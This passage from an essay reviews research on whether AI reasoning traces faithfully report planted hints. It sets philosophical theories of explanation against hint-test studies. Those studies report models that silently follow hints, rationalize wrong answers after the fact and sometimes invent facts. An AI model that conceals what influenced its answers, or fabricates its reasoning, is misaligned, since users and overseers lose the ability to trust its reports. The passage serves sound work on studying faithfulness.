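If completeness depends on the audience, a developer might excuse an awkward omission by claiming that readers don't care about it. The natural reply is that completeness depends on the inquirer's interests, not the explainer's. In Hanson's accident, the physician usually talks about injuries because of who is listening. If she had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the haemorrhage wouldn't answer the question, even though she is a physician.

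Lewis adds that telling people what they hope to hear has no merit of its own. He imagines someone who thinks a good explanation of any current event must reveal a CIA plot. If there was no plot, we should tell this person so. Similarly, a user who hopes the model worked carefully has an interest in knowing whether it did, which a merely reassuring trace doesn't serve.

This suggests testing an omission by asking whether a reader who learned the omitted fact would decide differently, given her own aims. The test doesn't rely on what the explainer claims about readers. The teacher would decide differently, so omitting the copied total is a fault even if she never asked about it.

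A weakness of this reply is that the writer's convenience still affects what an explanation includes. In the communication-first model, the cost of a message includes the speaker's effort and could even include politeness. Suppose mentioning the prompt in the teacher's example had a cost of more than 1 for the model, perhaps because training had penalised such admissions. The model would then cite only the third side in both cases. A teacher who knew about the cost would learn nothing from the omission, and the goodness of the explanation would be 0. A teacher who didn't know would still infer case 1, and in case 2 the goodness would be −1. The cost therefore makes the omission more likely without making it less harmful to someone who doesn't know about the cost.

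### A trace as working memory

All of this assumes that a trace is a message. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trace is better understood as the state of a computation, meaning the information that one stage passes to the next.

They ask us to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds we lose all memory of our work, and in each interval we can read the board and add one word. We would write down the results we expected to need and leave out most of the work behind them. We might also use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

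A language model is in much the same position, since each round of its computation adds one token. Each round passes on only the text so far and information the model could recompute from it. A state needs to contain only what later rounds will use, and many different computations can lead to the same state.

This suggests why a trace might omit the hint without any attempt to hide it. The prompt stays in the text, so the model can reread the hint, and a note that the total came from the hint adds nothing to its working memory. Writing "c = 13 cm" is useful because later rounds can use the result without repeating the calculation.

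Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and so on) to illustrate two misconceptions. The first is that a trace contains the whole process. A program can calculate each Catalan number from the earlier ones, so it needs the first five to reach 42. Levy and colleagues think we wouldn't regard those five numbers as an explanation of how the program reached 42, because the list leaves out the method.

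The second is that the model must use the words as we understand them. A program could add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would store the list as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still report 42. Similarly, a model could write "c = 23 cm" and treat it as 13 cm.

The second example is a stronger objection than the first. On Lewis's account, "the program calculated 42 from 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14" gives part of the causal history of 42, so it explains something, though not the method. The shifted list would mislead anyone who read its numbers literally. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often models use words in private ways. Levy and colleagues leave that question open. They think real encodings are probably more intricate than their example, but suggest that training on human language may incline models to use words in roughly their ordinary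 senses.

They describe a conflict between using a trace as memory and using it as explanation. The text that best helps a model continue a computation may be repetitive or unreadable, while a clear account of past steps may leave out something the model needs for the next one.

### Explaining without addressing anyone

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from some of the same facts. Information from one round has to pass through the written tokens to reach later steps, so reading them is an unusually direct way to study what the model is doing. Models don't normally get the same benefit from writing a long row of dots instead. People use language both to think and to communicate, so a text can be a tool for thought and still be readable. nostalgebraist expects hidden meanings mainly where training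 gives a model a reason to conceal its reasoning.

In the same post, nostalgebraist objects to a common test of faithfulness, which asks whether the answer depends on the trace alone. A trace could fail this test and still be an accurate record if the same earlier reasoning produced both the trace and the answer. In some experiments, researchers insert mistakes into a trace and check whether the answer follows them. nostalgebraist compares this to a machine that takes over your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. If you then regain control and have to name the language of Paris, the honest answer is "French", even though it contradicts what the machine made you say. nostalgebraist later corrected the post's account of a different experiment but kept its main conclusions.

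It also argues that human explanations omit factors too. Many things influence a difficult decision. People are unaware of some of them and would need too many words to list the rest. This is a good reason not to demand that a trace include every influence, but it doesn't excuse every omission. A pupil who copied a total from a neighbour can't defend his written working by saying that nobody's explanation is complete. We accept omissions from people when the missing factors wouldn't change what we do next, and we can apply the same test to models.

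Lewis's distinction between an act of explaining and a piece of explanatory information offers a way to answer the objection that a trace addresses no one. An act has a speaker and usually an audience, while the information is a proposition about the event's causal history. A theory can provide such information by implying it, even if nobody draws the inference. Sherlock Holmes can explain the clues to himself and tell no one. So a trace could explain part of an answer without being a message, if its words, read in their ordinary sense, are true of the computation.

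If this reply is right, what such a text omits means much less. If Alice had written "late" in a private notebook, Bob couldn't infer that Charlie had forgiven him for the birthday. The teacher's inference from the missing hint also depends on a writer who would have mentioned it. If the trace is only working memory, its statements may still inform her, but she shouldn't conclude anything from what it leaves out.

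In practice, people use traces as explanations. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that readers treat the text as a second product alongside the answer, and that it can build trust. When a company shows users a trace in reply to "How did you get this?", the company is explaining, even if the model wasn't. Similarly, if someone answers a question by handing over another person's notes, the notes can mislead as an answer even if they weren't misleading when they were written.

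The company can prevent this false inference by telling readers that the trace consists of working notes and may omit an influence. Readers still wouldn't learn of the hint unless the company trained models to disclose such influences in the trace, or found them by separate tests and reported them alongside it.

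## What experiments with planted hints show about omission

Researchers usually study the influences that a trace leaves out by planting one. They add a hint that suggests an answer to a question and, if the model adopts that answer, check whether the trace mentions the hint. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student's written reasons mention the note.

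### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a typical version of the test:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, and record the new answer and trace.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to the hinted one.
4. Ask another language model, acting as a judge, whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

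The acknowledgement rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 for which the judge answers yes. Suppose a model answers 30 to the triangle problem alone and 32 when the prompt includes the false total. That case is kept, and it lowers the rate if the trace doesn't mention the total.

Step 3 can go wrong by chance. A model that is unsure which of four options is right may switch to the hinted one for a reason other than the hint, in which case its trace omits nothing by leaving the hint out. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping only questions the model first answers correctly. It also uses open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

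Step 4 depends on what counts as acknowledgement. A trace may mention a hint but reject it, or mention it once and then give other grounds for the hinted answer. Young's judge therefore had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) counts a trace as acknowledging the cue only if the trace states a decision to tailor the answer to it.

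### Acknowledgement rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the options in their prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, that their accuracy fell by up to 36%, and that their traces never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) put suggested answers in the prompt. When a suggestion changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

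Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Acknowledgement was least common (35.5%) when the hint claimed that the model had chosen the option itself in an earlier conversation, and most common (79.4%) when the hint presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

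DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier figure, but the increase is poor evidence that the model had become more open about using hints. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge may have accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies.

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on the judge. Young also scored the same cases with a method that first searched for key phrases and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, it rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, moving them from one of the least acknowledged kinds of hint to the most acknowledged. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor without presenting his opinion as a reason for the answer.

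Mehta (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that only 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with Young's because they include every trial, even those in which the hint had no effect on the answer, and few readers would object to a trace that left out such a hint.

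When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But a model can reread the prompt when answering, so it may have found the hint only then. Telling models in advance to report hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of prompts that contained none. Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a response like "I notice no hints" may have counted as a false report.

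The study by Gema and colleagues includes some of the largest open models of 2026, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Its cues indicate a person's preferences, such as their politics, and the model has to take a position on an issue such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The cue appears either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, such as an email search. It is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model has to infer it.

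All 15 models stated the decision to follow the preference less often when it came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between the tool and the user was 0.08 for GLM 5.2 and 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this also holds for arithmetic, a trace is less likely to mention a false total from a retrieved document than one the user typed. Omitting the total from the document would also do more harm, because the user is less likely to have seen it.

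### Unfaithful, or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava, whose final version appeared in July 2026, think these tests treat incomplete traces as unfaithful ones. They tested three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and repeated part of the work with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B. They used three hints:

- The professor hint is a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, say, B.
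- The metadata hint gives the answer inside tags of the kind that programs use to label data.
- The black-square hint marks an option with black squares, after worked examples in which the squares marked the correct one.

When a hint changed a small model's answer, the trace failed to acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of cases for every type of hint and set of questions tested. The rate was close to 100% for the metadata and black-square hints. For the larger models, the lowest rate was about 65%.

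Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other measures to the silent traces. Filler Tokens replaces the trace with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the silent traces passed. The share was highest for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares, at 29% to 61% depending on the question set. The other measure, FUR, retrains the model to forget one step at a time and counts the trace as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without a trace. Among the Llama-3.2-3B traces to which FUR applied, at least half passed. But none of Gemma's 83 silent traces with the professor hint on StrategyQA, one of the three question sets, passed either measure.

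FUR applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, which can leave few cases to test. For Llama-3-8B on another dataset, OpenbookQA, it applied to 15 of the 175 traces that didn't mention the professor hint, and 13 of those passed.

These results show that a trace that omits the hint can still affect the answer, but they don't contradict the hint test. Suppose that replacing the first five steps of the triangle trace with dots stopped the model from answering 32, because it needed to find 13 before it could match the three sides to the line in the prompt. Those steps would then be causally relevant, as Barez and colleagues require, but the trace would still omit the hint.

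### Sixteen chances to mention the hint

The main evidence that silent traces are only incomplete comes from running the models repeatedly. Zaman and Srivastava reason that if a silent trace is a compressed report, further attempts should sometimes produce one that mentions the hint, while if the model is genuinely unfaithful, further attempts shouldn't help. They ran each question 128 times. Let n be the number of runs that gave the hinted answer, and c the number of those whose traces acknowledged the hint. Then

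faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. The fraction is the probability that k randomly chosen traces all omit the hint, so the formula gives the probability that at least one acknowledges it.

With the professor hint, Gemma's score was close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, the small models' scores hardly rose as k increased. Qwen-3-32B improved with all three hints, but most with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, which they attribute to tight limits on length.

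A model can score high on faithful@16 even if most of its traces omit the hint. If 100 runs give the hinted answer and 10 of their traces acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84. A user normally reads one trace, and in this example nine traces in ten omit the hint.

The score also can't fall as k increases, and it rises whenever some of the traces acknowledge the hint, whatever the reason. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas they found very different curves. But growth from chance mentions depends on the starting rate. In their first test, which always took the most probable token, Gemma switched to the professor's answer on 1,427 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and acknowledged the hint on 246 of them (17%). With the metadata hint, it acknowledged the hint on 10 of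 2,282 (0.4%). If each trace independently acknowledged the hint at these rates, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 traces would be 95% for the professor hint and 7% for the metadata hint. Chance mentions would therefore produce roughly the pattern they found, without any assumption about compression.

Errors by the judge may also have raised the scores. In a sample checked by hand, only 36% of the traces that the judge passed acknowledged the hint, and the judge passed only 31% of all the traces that acknowledged it. It also wrongly passed about one in ten silent traces. If it made independent errors at that rate, a set of 16 silent traces would have an 81% chance of including at least one false pass. The flat curves for the other hints show that the judge didn't err this often everywhere, but some of Gemma's 0.9 could be due to its errors. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the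 Filler Tokens and FUR tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and the results hardly changed, but that check doesn't cover faithful@k.

Drawing more samples also doesn't test whether traces omit hints because they are too short, since it doesn't let any single trace run longer. Mentioning the professor takes about ten words. Young found no consistent relation between trace length and acknowledgement. GPT-OSS-120B had a median trace length of 951 tokens and an acknowledgement rate of 84.9%, while OLMo-3-7B-Think had a median of 3,818 tokens and a rate of 56.9%.

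A second trace that mentions the professor from the hint shows that the model can mention him, but not why the first trace didn't. The first trace may have been a summary that left him out, or the hint may have affected the model differently on the first run.

Models almost never mention some kinds of hints. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a human recommendation as worth acknowledging, but not a tag or a black square. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often use a bare answer without mentioning it but are more likely to mention a hint written as an equation, which would make sense if they have to work the equation out in writing. Training may also contribute. In the arithmetic task from *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a model could get about 75% of the answers right just by copying the guessed number.

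Models can still mention tags, and those in Young's study acknowledged a similar metadata hint in 69.9% of cases. They were trained to write long traces, so the difference may be due to the models as much as to the hint.

### Effects that pass through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava also used mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect according to the route it takes. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the trace written without the hint, cₕ the silent trace written with it, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

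direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in an answer's probability when we add the hint but keep the old trace. The indirect effect is the change when we leave the hint out but use the trace that the hint produced. Suppose the probability of 32 is 0.01 for the triangle problem with no hint and its normal trace. If adding the false total to the prompt raises it to 0.05, the direct effect is 0.04. If instead swapping in the trace that ends "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" raises it to 0.90, the indirect effect is 0.89.

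The professor hint had an indirect effect reliably different from zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The indirect effect was usually larger than the direct effect with the black squares hint and usually smaller with the metadata hint. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so those traces made the hinted answer less likely.

This is good evidence that many silent traces influence the answer rather than being added after the model has settled on it, but not that they explain the answer adequately. In the triangle example, the indirect effect is large because the model repeats the sum it has just written. That line screens off the hint and doesn't show where the number came from.

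Barez and colleagues note the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of it "remains a dangerous risk". They are right that a user who relies on the answer 32 is no better off if we call the trace incomplete. The size of the risk, however, also depends on how often a model follows hints in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore multiply two rates:

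undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose traces disclose it)

In Young's figures, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints far more often than Seed-1.6-Flash (68.3% against 39.7%), but it also followed them about twice as often (44.6% against 22.4%). So for both models, the hint influenced the answer without being acknowledged in roughly 14% of the runs that included one.

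### Nudged reasoning

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a 2025 blog post, offers a different account of these tests. Like the view of a trace as working memory, it starts from the idea that mentioning a hint seldom helps a model continue. On this account, the hint is never a separate step in the reasoning but slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it, or whether to go back and check.

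The post describes a hypothetical case in which a sentence favouring one option has a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. If a trace has ten places where such a sentence could appear, the chance of at least one rises from about 40% to 65%. Each sentence might have appeared without the hint, so none of them reveals it.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave the model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B prompts that included a professor's supposed opinion as a hint. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of a wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they took one trace that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and counted how often it reached the same wrong answer. They repeated this with the first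 two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The wrong answer generally became more common as they copied more sentences, usually without a sudden jump. They also found that the word "Wait", which this model often uses when it starts to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Macar and colleagues selected traces that ended in the wrong answer, and copying more of such a trace should make that answer more likely, whether or not a hint influenced the trace. It would be better to compare these traces with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The result for "Wait" doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing responses with and without hints.

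*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation. In silent traces on medical questions, misleading evidence brought the probability of the wrong answer to 0.5 about a third of the way through, while a suggested answer did so only about 70% of the way through. The later timing could partly reflect when models normally settle on an answer.

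Other experiments suggest that models sometimes settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* found that researchers could often read Gemma-2 9B's answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. When they altered those activations to favour a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false facts to support it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer.

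*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) sets the task of predicting, before the model writes anything, whether a hint will change its answer. Successful prediction would not show whether the model decided early or the hint steadily nudged it toward an answer, since both could be equally predictable. Each account may be true of different cases.

The triangle example fits nudging poorly because the hint acts only at step 6. If we copied the first five steps into a prompt without the hint, the model would almost certainly go on to answer 30. If we also copied step 6, it would probably answer 32. One clause in that step could report the hint's effect.

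Nudging seems more likely when the model has to weigh considerations. The blog post reports that a job applicant's ethnicity and gender affected how often a model called the applicant too senior for the job, and how often it then mentioned the value of seniority. A trace can be nudged in this way without containing a false sentence.

Nudging explains why a trace omits a hint, but it doesn't excuse the omission. The trace could cover the many small influences with one general statement, as Strevens's procedure does, such as "the professor's opinion may have made me favour B". Readers would need that statement even more if the nudges were hard to see. In informal tests reported in the post, more capable models that could answer the original question often accepted the flawed reasoning in a nudged trace.

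### One silent trace under each account

The metadata hint changed Gemma's answer on 2,282 of the 2,376 questions in ARC-Easy, and the judge found no acknowledgement of the hint in the traces for 2,272 of them. One of these traces might give scientific reasons for a wrong option and never mention the hint.

| Account | Is the omission a fault? | For which question or reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Yes | Anyone who asks why the model chose that option, since the tag made the choice highly probable |
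| Railton | It loses explanatory information, but the account can't rank the loss against others | Any reader |
| Lewis | Yes | A reader who believes the scientific reasons decided the answer, but not the researcher who planted the tag |
| Lipton | Yes | "Why this option rather than the one it chose without the tag?" but not "Why this option rather than a refusal?" |
| Screening off | No, if the trace names the option before the answer | Any reader |
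| Woodward | The tag is relevant, but no rule requires the trace to mention it | Someone who wants to know how to change the answer |
| Strevens | Yes, if the account has to start from the prompt | Someone who asks why the trace favours that option, not only why the answer matches the trace |
| Causal abstraction | Yes, if the trace describes a comparison of the options that didn't determine the answer | Someone who wants to know how the model reached it |
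| Pragmatic theories | Yes | A user deciding whether to trust the answer, a developer looking for the fault, or an overseer |
| Trace as working memory | Not as a note | Anyone to whom a company presents the trace as an explanation |

Some of these accounts disagree about Llama-3.2-3B's results. The same kind of tag changed its answer on only 160 of the 2,376 questions, about 7%, and the judge found no acknowledgement of the tag in any of those traces. Hempel requires an explanation to make the outcome highly probable, so if all we know is that the prompt contained a tag, the tag doesn't explain any of the 160 answers. Under Lipton's condition, each omission is still a fault, because the model chose a different option without the tag.

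Lipton's verdict seems better here. The program always took the most probable token in this test, so random sampling did not contribute to the change. Although the tag rarely affects Llama's answers, a reader of one of those 160 traces has as much reason to want to know about it as a reader of one of Gemma's.
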